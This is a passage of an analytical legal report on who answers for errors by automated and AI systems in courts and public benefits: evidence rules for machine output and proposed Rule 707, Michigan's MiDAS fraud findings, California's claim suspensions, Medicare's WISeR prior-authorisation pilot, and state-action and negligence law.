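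Courts use one of two main tests to decide whether expert evidence is reliable. Under *Frye v. United States* (1923), the method must be generally accepted by scientists in the field. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which governs federal courts and has influenced most states, a judge asks whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether standards control its use. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which codifies this approach, the testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case.

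Most of those questions have answers for TrueAllele, although in 2016 a panel of presidential science advisers found good evidence for such programs only on fairly simple mixtures. Hardly any have answers for Cybercheck. No one had to answer them for COMPAS, because the rules of evidence generally do not apply at sentencing. A judge may therefore send someone to prison partly because of a score that might have been inadmissible at trial.

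The Sixth Amendment separately gives a defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not rely on a laboratory certificate alone to prove that a substance was cocaine, because the defendant was entitled to question the analyst. Machine output usually falls outside this right because courts treat a witness as a person who makes a statement. In 2015, the Ninth Circuit held that a location marker generated automatically by Google Earth was not a person's statement.

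New York's highest court took the same view of TrueAllele in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). John Wakefield argued that the source code was his real accuser. The court held that the code was not a witness, and that he had been able to question Perlin, who testified. This makes some sense, since a program can't lie or forget as a human witness can. But its output can depend on a choice its author made years earlier, and a lawyer who has never seen the code may not know to ask about that choice. Mosher's testimony about Cybercheck shows the problem, because the defence could question him for hours but could not run the program.

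A defendant who can't confront the machine may still argue that he needs its code for a fair trial, and the company may then claim that the code is a trade secret. Courts have disagreed even about the same product. In 2015 a California appeals court refused to give Martell Chubbs the source code of TrueAllele because he had not shown that he needed it to test the program's reliability. The New Jersey court's decision to grant access seems better, at least where a reliability hearing is still to come. Software companies often show their code to a competitor's experts in patent lawsuits, as the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler has pointed out, and the competitor has far more reason to copy it than a public defender does.

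### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 governs expert testimony, but it is less clear what happens when nobody testifies as an expert. A police employee might run a face search, print the result and tell the jury about it without knowing how the software works. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) uses a similar example of a witness who merely "pressed the button". Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts.

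The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the version published in 2025, a court could admit machine-generated evidence without an expert only if the evidence met the four requirements of Rule 702, according to the National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025). The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments. The committee voted 8–1 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the public could comment until 16 February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

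Supporters argued that a party should not be able to avoid the reliability test by offering AI output without an expert witness. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* explains the group's view that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should meet the same standard. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, particularly in criminal cases.

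Some critics saw no need for the rule. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). A witness quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) had searched the case law up to January 2026 and found no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. This finding doesn't contradict the ACLU, because the search covered generative AI, not face matches, and many criminal cases end in a plea before a judge writes about the evidence.

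The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, objected to the rule's wording because an ordinary computer printout is literally "machine-generated". Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The foundation also feared that the rule would encourage weak evidence, presumably by showing lawyers how to offer it without an expert. Roth answered that current law already lets them do that.

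The committee largely accepted the criticisms of the wording. Its May 2026 redraft covers "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. The side offering the evidence would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The other side would also receive reasonable notice.

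A draft note to judges lists further questions, including whether anyone has validated the system under conditions like those in the case, whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have access to it, and whether someone could reproduce the output from its records. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude them, unless an expert can show through testing that it is rarely wrong. These questions would probably help defendants more than the rule itself, because judges could also use them in cases under Rule 702.

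Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes a different solution in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). He notes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Bellin would extend the hearsay rule, which generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to statements by AI. Furman doubts that the rule fits, since it exists to protect cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

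Bellin could reasonably answer that hearsay law also excludes statements by people who have died, who can't be questioned either. His approach would keep out the officer's account of ChatGPT without a debate about algorithms. But the exceptions to the hearsay rule were designed for human speech and business files. A judge deciding whether to admit a DNA program's output under one of them would still have to decide whether the program was reliable, and with Rule 707 the judge would at least know what to look for.

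In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish its redraft for a new round of comments until it had consulted technology experts. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the rule was then more than three years from taking effect in any form. The committee opened its 15 October meeting with a panel on deepfakes, a separate problem for which it has another draft rule, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). In the autumn Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 707 is still a draft, and its prospects look poor.

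### What the rule would have changed

Loomis, Pickett and the Ohio defendants were all in state courts, where federal evidence rules do not apply. But many states copy those rules, so a similar state rule could have applied to later cases like theirs.

Such a rule would not have helped Loomis, because the redraft concerns evidence at trial and he was challenging his sentence. To protect defendants like him, a state would have to require validation of risk scores before judges use them at sentencing, which the court in *Loomis* did not do.

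In Ohio, prosecutors presented Mosher as an expert, so the ordinary test for expert evidence already applied to Cybercheck. Rule 707 would have mattered if they had responded to the attacks on his credibility by having a detective read out the report instead. They would then have needed another expert who could explain the software or, in rare cases, strong validation studies. No such studies are public. The rule would not have affected the complaint against Holley in New York or prevented Jason Killinger's arrest on a casino's face match, because police do not have to meet trial standards when they make an arrest.

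Pickett's case would probably have had the same outcome. Perlin was available to testify as an expert, so Rule 702's standards would have governed TrueAllele in a court that followed the federal rules. The draft note's question about the opposing side's access to the system would have supported Pickett's request for the code. But the note also allows good testing to make up for a lack of explanation, and Cybergenetics relied on that argument.

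## Fraud flags and automated denials in public benefits

Corey Pickett's lawyers could challenge the DNA software before a jury heard its result. But people who depend on public benefits often learn of an automated decision only after their payments stop, and few have a lawyer. Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system decide which claimants had committed fraud, and the mistakes took years to undo.

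### How a mismatch became fraud in Michigan

Michigan had good reason to want a better system for handling unemployment claims. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency struggled with a surge in claims during the Great Recession, and state auditors estimated that mistakes and undetected fraud had cost $260 million, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). In October 2013 the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Two contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, played key roles in developing and introducing it. Government Technology reports that MiDAS ran without human backup until 7 August 2015.

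MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with what their employers reported. Claimants gave their earnings week by week, but employers reported wages for a whole quarter, so the agency spread those wages evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job and honestly claims benefits for the other eight. Her wages for the quarter come to $6,500, and

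$6,500 ÷ 13 = $500 a week.

MiDAS would find $500 of unreported earnings in each of the eight weeks, although she earned nothing in any of them.

Fraud requires a claimant to have knowingly given false information, so a mismatch alone does not prove it. MiDAS therefore sent claimants a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had thought they were entitled to benefits. The questionnaire usually went to their online account with the agency, and they had ten days to answer. If they did not reply, MiDAS treated that as proof that they had lied. But the system was reviewing cases from as far back as 2007, and people who had found a job years earlier had no reason to keep checking their accounts. Claimants could appeal within 30 days, but this was little help to those who had not seen the decision.

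The agency then demanded the benefits back, with interest and a penalty of up to four times their value. If the woman in the example had received $300 a week for eight weeks, she would owe $2,400 in benefits and up to $9,600 in penalties. The agency could collect by taking part of her wages and her tax refunds. It demanded nearly $20,000 from Grant Bauserman and seized his refunds before it withdrew its finding against him. In April 2016 the state's auditor general reported that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17 (2016).

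### What the state's reviews found

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. A state review of some of these cases found that the system was wrong 93 percent of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency acknowledged that MiDAS had falsely accused about 20,000 people in cases it decided alone.

The agency also reviewed about 28,000 cases in which staff played some part. By May 2017 it had examined 14,454 of them and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 percent (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). Human involvement seems to have helped, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases. But an error rate of nearly half is still very high, and 72 percent of the reversals came from averaging wages over a quarter. Staff who accepted the average would have repeated the computer's mistake. This is a problem for any safeguard that requires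 only some human involvement, as European limits on fully automated decisions may in practice.

The reversal rate may overstate the share of claimants who were innocent. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging, so the agency reversed cases that relied on it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and many employers did not. Some of these claimants may have worked while claiming benefits, but the agency should not have penalised them when it could not show that they had.

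The review ended in August 2017, almost four years after MiDAS began. By then, the state was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). A refund does not make up for everything a family goes through during the years the state has its money. Bridge Michigan reported that the agency later awarded the consulting firm Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

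### How the courts treated the officials and the contractors

Section 1983 does not allow damages claims against a state agency, so Bauserman and two other claimants sued under the due process clause of Michigan's constitution. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that claimants could seek damages for a violation of that clause. The state agreed to settle for $20 million that October. Only the agency was a defendant, so the settlement did not require the companies behind MiDAS to contribute.

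Patti Jo Cahoo and other claimants sued agency officials and the contractors in federal court. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, which at that stage had to assume the claimants' allegations were true, refused to give the officials qualified immunity from the due process claim. In 2023, when the case returned with evidence about what each official had done, the court granted immunity to the two remaining supervisors, Stephen Geskey and Sharon Moffett-Massey (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, FindLaw).

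The contractors had to rely on other defences, since private companies generally can't claim qualified immunity. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Supreme Court had denied it even to guards at a privately run prison. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, FAST and CSG argued that MiDAS had not decided the plaintiffs' cases entirely by itself, and that the plaintiffs could not trace their injuries to the companies. Judge David Lawson refused to dismiss the case on those grounds, but neither he nor the Sixth Circuit found the companies liable.

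The argument about tracing the injury has some force, because a builder does not choose its client's policy and the agency was responsible for deciding to treat silence as guilt. But a company that helps turn that policy into software can foresee what will happen to a claimant who never opens the questionnaire. The two groups of defendants also relied on different defenses, as often happens after a handoff. Officials can say that the law on new software was unclear, and the software's maker can say that the officials were in charge.

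### California stops 1.1 million claims

California first made the opposite mistake of paying claims too readily. In May 2020 a federal watchdog warned its Employment Development Department (EDD) to expect at least $1.2 billion in potential fraud, based on 2.9 million new claims from the first weeks of the pandemic. Some key defences did not start until September or October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California failed to heed warnings of unemployment benefit fraud for months* (2021). The EDD estimated that it had paid $810 million on claims in prisoners' names. State officials later estimated total fraud at about $20 billion, most of it in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, an emergency federal programme for people who could not normally claim unemployment benefits, such as the self-employed.

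Around New Year's Day 2021, the department reviewed nearly 10 million claims under that programme. It suspended 1.4 million of them, according to an early count by the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2021), the state legislature's nonpartisan adviser. The office could not tell what information had led to the flags. The Constitution generally entitles people to notice and a chance to respond before they lose benefits, but the department stopped the payments first and began sending notices in batches on 6 January.

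The office later reported that the department and a contractor, Thomson Reuters, had flagged 1.1 million claims, and that the department had confirmed 600,000 of them as legitimate. Claimants had to prove their identity through ID.me, a private verification company, or the department would permanently close their accounts, according to the passage that CalMatters (2022) quotes.

Those figures give a rough estimate of the precision of the flags. If all the other claims were fraudulent,

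500,000 ÷ 1,100,000 ≈ 45 percent

of the flags were correct. The true share could be lower, because some genuine claimants may have failed the identity check or given up. It could also be somewhat higher, because somebody can prove who they are and still not qualify for benefits. Either way, a flag was no basis for stopping a payment without asking the claimant anything.

In September 2020 Bank of America, which issued the department's benefit debit cards, froze 344,000 of them. The department had no plan for unfreezing the accounts of legitimate claimants. The California State Auditor (2021) found that the department also did not measure how well its fraud tools worked, so it could not know whether they were needlessly delaying payments to honest people.

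The department could have discovered the danger with a small test, by picking 1,000 flagged claims at random, asking those claimants for proof of identity and continuing to pay everyone else. If 55 percent of all flagged claims were legitimate, the estimate from a sample of that size would nearly always have fallen between 52 and 58 percent. The test might have taken two weeks, and criminals would have received some payments in the meantime, which is a real cost when organised gangs are stealing billions. But the department could have stopped the most suspicious claims at once, such as those in prisoners' names, because prison records are independent evidence and prisoners are not available for work.

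In January 2024, the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Thomson Reuters over the accuracy of its fraud-detection software. A later assessment from California's Employment Development Department evaluates how well the Thomson Reuters and ID.me tools detect fraud. The state auditor had found no measurement of their effectiveness from the time the department suspended the claims.

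### Medicare asks companies to approve treatment

Michigan and California used software to look for fraud, and the federal government's Medicare programme is now using it to look for unnecessary treatment. Original Medicare, which the government runs itself, covers about half of the 67 million people in Medicare, most of whom are over 65. For most procedures, doctors treat the patient and then send in a claim. Under prior authorisation, they first ask whether Medicare will pay.

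In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year test of prior authorisation called WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model. It covers more than a dozen kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal. The test is running in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state a private technology company reviews the requests with the help of AI.

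A doctor can choose not to ask for approval in advance, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. In both cases, Medicare's ordinary claims contractors still formally approve or deny the claim, but they have to follow the company's determination. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's watchdog, concludes that the WISeR model "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. Unlike the school district staff in Baltimore County, who could cancel an Omnilert alert, the Medicare contractors cannot cancel a WISeR denial.

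CMS requires a licensed clinician to make every final decision to refuse authorisation. Figures from Texas suggest that this check matters. The company there approved about 62 percent of requests at first and 84 percent after a physician had reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Of every 100 requests, about 38 were not approved at first, and physicians approved 22 of those. This reflects well on the physicians but poorly on the first stage, unless many doctors supplied missing records before the physician review.

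A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes and ask to speak to another clinician. But the formal appeals process applies to denied claims, and doctors normally submit a claim after treatment. So to appeal, the doctor may have to treat the patient first without knowing whether anyone will pay, a risk few will take for a costly back operation.

### What the companies earn from a denial

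Medicare pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of reviewing claims. The WISeR companies instead receive a share of the money Medicare does not spend, which the EFF says can reach 20 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. DLA Piper (2026) reports that CMS believes this gives the companies no incentive to deny requests, only to get decisions right the first time. A company earns nothing from a denial that a patient overturns on appeal. CMS also monitors denials and can cut a company's pay or remove the company.

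The safeguards are weaker than they sound, because a low quality score reduces payments by only 5 to 10 percent, according to CMS records that the EFF obtained. Suppose a company receives 20 percent of the savings on treatments that cost $1,000 each. It makes 1,000 justified denials and earns $200,000. Now suppose it also wrongly denies 200 requests, and doctors get 20 of those decisions reversed. Even with the largest quality cut, it earns

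1,180 × $200 × 0.9 = $212,400.

The company makes $12,400 more by refusing 180 patients care that Medicare should have covered. If it wrongly denied only 100 requests and doctors reversed ten, it would earn $196,200, which is less than it would earn by approving them all. The quality cut can therefore discourage a moderate number of wrong denials, but it is capped, and a company that has reached the cap loses nothing more by denying another request.

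The result depends heavily on how often doctors contest denials. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to original Medicare, patients and doctors appealed about 12 percent of refused requests in 2023 and won more than 80 percent of the appeals, so they overturned about a tenth of all refusals. If doctors in the example got half of the wrong denials reversed instead, the company would earn $198,000, less than it would have earned by deciding honestly. CMS could also remove a company that denied too much, which would cost the company far more than a quality cut, but CMS would need to notice the problem and find a replacement.

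The records show very different patterns across companies. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests between them in the first three months, and Virtix, which reviews requests in Washington, refused more than it approved. None of this proves that any company has denied care to make money. Some of the refusals were probably correct, since CMS chose treatments that it believed doctors often gave unnecessarily.

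### Late decisions and blank letters

Most early complaints were about delay. The companies are supposed to answer within three days, but one request waited 83 days. At the University of Washington's hospitals, approvals that had taken one to three days took 15 to 20, and almost 100 patients were waiting for steroid injections in April 2026, according to a report by Senator Cantwell's office. RISE Health's *New report* describes an Arizona patient with severe back pain who received two AI-generated denials before getting relief. Tahir (2026) wrote in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous".

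Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about problems it had noticed (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of denials. Genzeon took "full responsibility", and Zyter said that its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical reviews. That may be true, but a doctor who receives a blank letter cannot tell what to correct before asking again.

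In Ohio, a company called Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that it had not fully tested its software. CMS kept to the date, and Innovaccer said it would approve every request until the software was ready. This was a sensible default, because an approval might waste some of Medicare's money but would not deny a patient treatment. But Ohio doctors were still complaining in March about waiting weeks for an answer.

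### Whether Medicare saved money on needless care

CMS has a serious case for the pilot. It cites an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is waste, and unnecessary back surgery also exposes patients to pain and infection. Health economists at the USC Schaeffer Center think the pilot could save Medicare money.

The first study, by researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota, compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country over the program's first six months, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that steroid injections fell by about 15 percent relative to other states, and the other targeted treatments by about 20 percent. Treatments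 that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change. This makes it much more likely that WISeR caused the fall, because a general decline in such treatment would have affected them too.

The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop* points out that the study cannot determine whether patients needed the care they did not get. The effect also faded between the first quarter and the second. Doctors may have learned what the companies wanted to see, or patients stuck in January's backlog may have had their injections in the spring, in which case part of the early saving was only delayed spending. The more important question is whether the refused care was needed. Researchers could settle it by giving a random sample of refused requests to independent specialists who did not know what the company had decided.

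Even a large drop in use may save less than CMS hopes. Skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the targeted treatments, and spending on them grew largely because prices rose, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. Medicare can address high prices by paying less, which requires nothing of patients, and in January 2026 it moved to a flat rate for most skin substitutes.

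Congress has not decided what to do about WISeR. In May, GAO concluded that CMS should have sent the plan to Congress before it took effect, rejecting the health department's view that it was only guidance. In July, the Senate voted 50–46 along party lines against taking up a resolution to repeal it. Some Republicans also oppose the model, however, and the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a ban on its funding in June. That bill stalled, and a stopgap law that expires on 11 December left the model running.

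Lawmakers asked CMS in June for each state's approval, dismissal and appeal rates, according to a letter from Representative DelBene's office (2026). Appeal results would be the most useful of these, though they cover only people who appealed. CMS also planned to start exempting doctors with high approval rates in July, which should spare many patients a wait. But a planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment and air ambulances as possible additions, and patients who need either can't wait 15 days.

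### The three programmes compared

| | Michigan's MiDAS | California's flags | Medicare's WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | An online questionnaire that many claimants never saw | Began after payments had stopped | A decision letter, sometimes late or missing |
| Reasons | Inadequate, according to the state's auditor | The legislature's own adviser could not find out the criteria | Medicare's coverage rules, but some letters were blank |
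| Correction | A state review that ended almost four years after MiDAS began | After the claimant passed an identity check | Resubmission at any time, or an appeal once Medicare denies a claim |
| Incentive | The agency collected penalties of up to four times the benefits | Pressure to stop a scandal over fraud | The company keeps a share of what Medicare saves |

The Michigan agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016. This incentive gave officials less reason to ask why a computer was suddenly finding so much fraud, though it does not show that they wanted false accusations. In California, embarrassment over fraud had a similar effect without any payment per flag. Changing how vendors earn money would therefore not be enough, because an agency under pressure can also prefer a tool that flags too much.

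Deadlines mattered as much as software. Michigan treated claimants who did not respond within ten days as having committed fraud, and in California claimants who did not verify their identity lost their accounts. Those rules work only if honest people see the notice and can respond. An agency could instead keep paying anyone it has not reached until an employee has telephoned them or found evidence of fraud beyond the missed deadline. Some criminals would profit from this, so it would suit ordinary claims better than a sudden wave of suspicious ones.

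WISeR gives patients more protection than the other two programmes did, since a clinician reviews each refusal and nobody accuses the patient of a crime. But a wrong refusal is harder to detect, because a patient with back pain may not know whether an injection would have helped, whereas a claimant wrongly accused of fraud knows she did not commit it. The patient may accept the company's answer, and the company then receives its share of the saving. CMS could instead pay a fixed fee for each review, plus a bonus when independent clinicians agree with a random sample of the company's approvals and denials. The second opinions would cost money, but CMS would learn how often the companies are right.

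## Who answered for the errors: the cases compared

Public bodies have paid most of the known compensation in the cases described so far, and few of the companies involved have paid anything.

| Case | Who ran the AI | What reached officials | Who should have checked | What happened to the check | Who paid or faced discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Killinger, Reno | A casino, for itself | A face match with a barred man | A patrol officer | He explained away two valid licences | The casino settled; claims against the officer and city continue |
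| Harvey Murphy, Houston | Retailers, for themselves (alleged) | A name | Police | A photo line-up that relied on the match | Murphy sued the companies |
| Kimberlee Williams, Maryland | An unknown member of an email list | A name and photograph | Detectives in three counties | They compared photographs but not her whereabouts | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Kenwood High School | Omnilert, under contract | A picture of a suspected gun | School safety staff | They cancelled the alert, but the principal missed this | Lawsuit pending against the company and officials |
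| Michael Williams, Chicago | SoundThinking, under contract | The time and place of a gunshot | A company reviewer, then detectives | Detectives used the alert in a way the contract warned against | The city paid $500,000 |
| "Mark", San Francisco | Google, for itself | Photographs flagged as abuse | Google's reviewers, then police | Police cleared him after searching his account | Nobody; Google kept its ban |
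| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI, for itself | Nothing | OpenAI's staff | They banned the user but did not call police | Lawsuits pending |
| West Midlands Police | A police employee, using Copilot | An invented football match | The police force | Nobody confirmed the match | The chief constable stepped down; misconduct inquiry continues |
| Two US federal judges | Court staff, using chatbots | False quotations and witnesses | The judges' chambers | Drafts skipped the usual review | The judges replaced the orders and tightened their rules |
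| Cybercheck, Akron | Global Intelligence | A claim that a device was near a killing | Prosecutors and the judge | The judge excluded the evidence | Nobody, as far as is known |
| MiDAS, Michigan | The state, with contractors | Findings of fraud | Agency staff | Many cases had no human check | The state refunded $20.8 million and settled for $20 million |
| California's fraud flags | Thomson Reuters, under contract | Flags on 1.1 million claims | The benefits department | It stopped payments before checking | Nobody, as far as is known |

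Murphy's account and the claims in the pending lawsuits remain allegations. These cases became public because somebody sued, investigated or complained, so they can't show how often errors go uncorrected.

### What separates the cases

The Peppermill is the only company in the table that has paid an injured person, as far as public records show, and it ran its software for its own purposes. It was also unusually exposed to a lawsuit, because its guards had handcuffed Killinger before the police arrived, and he could sue over that without showing that the casino had caused his arrest. Contractors are usually less directly involved in the injury. SoundThinking's reviewers never met Michael Williams, and the state of Michigan, not FAST or CSG, seized people's tax refunds. A city that buys a system also has far more opportunity to test it than a patrol officer who gets a call from a casino, so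 it is fair for the city to pay more, though it is less clear that the contractor should pay nothing.

An official's responsibility is also easier to see when the system gives a place rather than a name. After an alert about a gun or a gunshot, an officer still has to decide whom to stop or charge. A face match or fraud flag already names someone, so the official may feel that only the paperwork remains. But a name is also easy to check, since police can ask where that person was at the time.

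Few of the errors happened because officials lacked time. Kenwood was the only case in which anyone had to decide within minutes, and the safety staff there got it right. In Reno, Jager could have released Killinger and investigated for as long as he liked. The West Midlands force had eight days to check its report, and Michigan's agency was reviewing claims that were years old. Most of these officials failed to check the output because they already believed it or because nobody had assigned them to check it.

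In Tumbler Ridge the harm came from a failure to act, which US law treats more leniently than a harmful action, for governments as well as companies. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not generally require officials to protect people from private violence. If a US police force ignored a company's accurate warning, the victims would probably have no constitutional claim, but someone police wrongly arrested because of a warning might have one. Lawsuits like those over Tumbler Ridge therefore give companies a reason to report more, while police risk liability mainly when they act on the reports.

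### When a company counts as the state

Someone harmed by a wrong output in the United States has five main routes to a remedy:

| Possible defendant | Usual claim | What the injured person must show | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company, as a state actor | Section 1983 | It acted jointly with the state, did an exclusively public job or acted under compulsion | It only supplied a tool or a tip |
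| A company, as a private business | Negligence or product liability | Its carelessness or a defect caused the harm | An official made the decision |
| An individual official | Section 1983 | The official violated a constitutional right | Reasonable reliance on a report, or qualified immunity |
| A city or county | Section 1983 | Its policy, custom or failure to train caused the violation | One employee made a mistake |
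| A state agency | State constitutional law, or an order to stop | The agency gave inadequate notice or reasons | Immunity from damages under section 1983 |

A constitutional claim against a company has advantages for the plaintiff. The company generally can't claim qualified immunity, and a successful plaintiff can usually recover legal fees. But the plaintiff first has to show that the company was a state actor.

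The leading test comes from the US Supreme Court's *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil Co* (1982). Lugar ran a truck stop in Virginia and owed money to his supplier. Under state law, the supplier only had to say it believed he might dispose of his property to avoid paying. A court clerk issued an order and the sheriff carried it out, tying up Lugar's property before he could respond. Thirty-four days later, a judge dismissed the order because the supplier had not proved the grounds for it.

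By five votes to four, the Court let Lugar sue the supplier under section 1983. It set two conditions. The harm must come from a right, privilege or rule that the state created, and the defendant must be someone a court can fairly call a state actor, for example because he acted with officials or had significant help from them. Lugar's claim that Virginia's procedure was itself unfair met both conditions. He could not sue the supplier for misusing a fair procedure, because that would be a private wrong.

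A casino that reports a wrong match is usually like a creditor who misuses a fair procedure, because the law expects the police to decide for themselves whether to arrest. It would be more like Lugar's supplier if the police had agreed to arrest anyone it named. In *Smith v. Brookshire Brothers* (1975), a federal appeals court held a supermarket liable under section 1983 because local police had arranged to arrest anyone the store accused of shoplifting, without investigating. Jager's testimony about accepting matches from reputable businesses comes fairly close to this. But police may habitually accept such matches without having an agreement with the casino, and the Supreme Court limited *Lugar* to seizures of property before judgment.

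A plaintiff who proves that a private company was a state actor may still lose. In *Tsao v. Desert Palace* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Nevada, treated Caesars Palace as a state actor because Las Vegas police had trained and authorised its guards to issue citations. But the gambler who sued lost her constitutional claim against the casino because she could not trace her treatment to the casino's own policy.

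### Whether AI vendors should count

Contractors that build AI for government agencies work more closely with the state than a casino does. Crawford and Schultz (2019), in *AI Systems as State Actors*, argued that courts should often treat these contractors as state actors. They pointed to lawsuits in Arkansas and Idaho over software that had cut disabled people's care. The plaintiffs sued only the agencies, and won orders against the programmes largely because the states had not given proper notice or explained the cuts. A court order against an agency does little to fix software that the agency does not understand. In Houston, where teachers challenged software that rated their work, no employee of the school district could explain how it reached its ratings.

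Crawford and Schultz argue that a vendor whose software recommends whom to penalise for fraud is closer to the contracted prison doctor in *West v. Atkins* than to a company that sells the prison a scalpel. The company supplies a tool, but the doctor exercises the judgement that the state owes its prisoners. Crawford and Schultz apply all three of the usual tests for state action.

Their public function argument has the least support in existing law. The Supreme Court recognises very few functions as exclusively governmental, and the Sixth Circuit has accepted little beyond holding elections, taking private land for public use and running a company-owned town. Private insurers also investigate fraud, which makes it harder to show that investigating benefit fraud is exclusively governmental.

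Compulsion suits cases in which the state dictated the design. In Houston, for instance, the state supplied the test scores, and federal funding depended on using the general kind of model at issue. But compulsion is an odd reason to make a vendor pay, because a vendor acting under compulsion had the least choice about what it built.

Joint participation has been the most successful argument so far for treating a private company as a state actor. After both sides had gathered evidence, Judge David Lawson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held in *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022) that CSG could still be sued as a state actor over MiDAS. CSG's employees worked in the same offices as state staff, used state email addresses and led mixed teams. CSG argued that the agency alone had decided the rules MiDAS applied, but Lawson thought the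 two had worked too closely for this to settle the question.

Lawson's reasoning helps people harmed by a system that a contractor built alongside officials, but it helps less when a vendor works from its own offices and sends the state a finished result. SoundThinking's reviewers may have more influence over where police go than CSG had over who lost benefits, yet they don't share an office or an email system with Chicago's police. To reach such vendors, courts would have to give more weight to an output's effects than to how closely the vendor's staff and officials cooperate.

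Crawford and Schultz think their theory may apply less well to risk scores, because a judge still chooses the sentence. They also exclude general-purpose AI, so under their theory OpenAI would not have to answer for a report that an immigration agent wrote with ChatGPT. The limit for risk scores could encourage vendors to leave every final decision to an official, even one who approves nearly everything. Michigan's staff-assisted fraud cases showed that many mistakes can get through despite that kind of involvement.

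Treating vendors as state actors would also not make every careless vendor liable. In *Daniels v. Williams* (1986), the Supreme Court held that mere negligence by an official does not violate the right to due process. A contractor that helped design a process that treats silence as guilt might therefore be liable, while one that accidentally introduced a coding error might not be. Patients in WISeR face a different obstacle because section 1983 covers state authority and Medicare is federal. In *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to allow a comparable damages claim against a company that ran a halfway house for the federal government.

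### Negligence and defective products

An ordinary negligence claim avoids the argument about state action. The injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. The company will often reply that an official made an independent decision to arrest or charge the person. This defence is weak when the company sells alerts so that police will act on them, but stronger when officials ignored a warning, as Chicago's detectives did when they relied on ShotSpotter for a shot inside a car. A contract disclaimer can support the defence by showing that the company told its customer about the limits, but it doesn't bind the person arrested, who never signed the contract.

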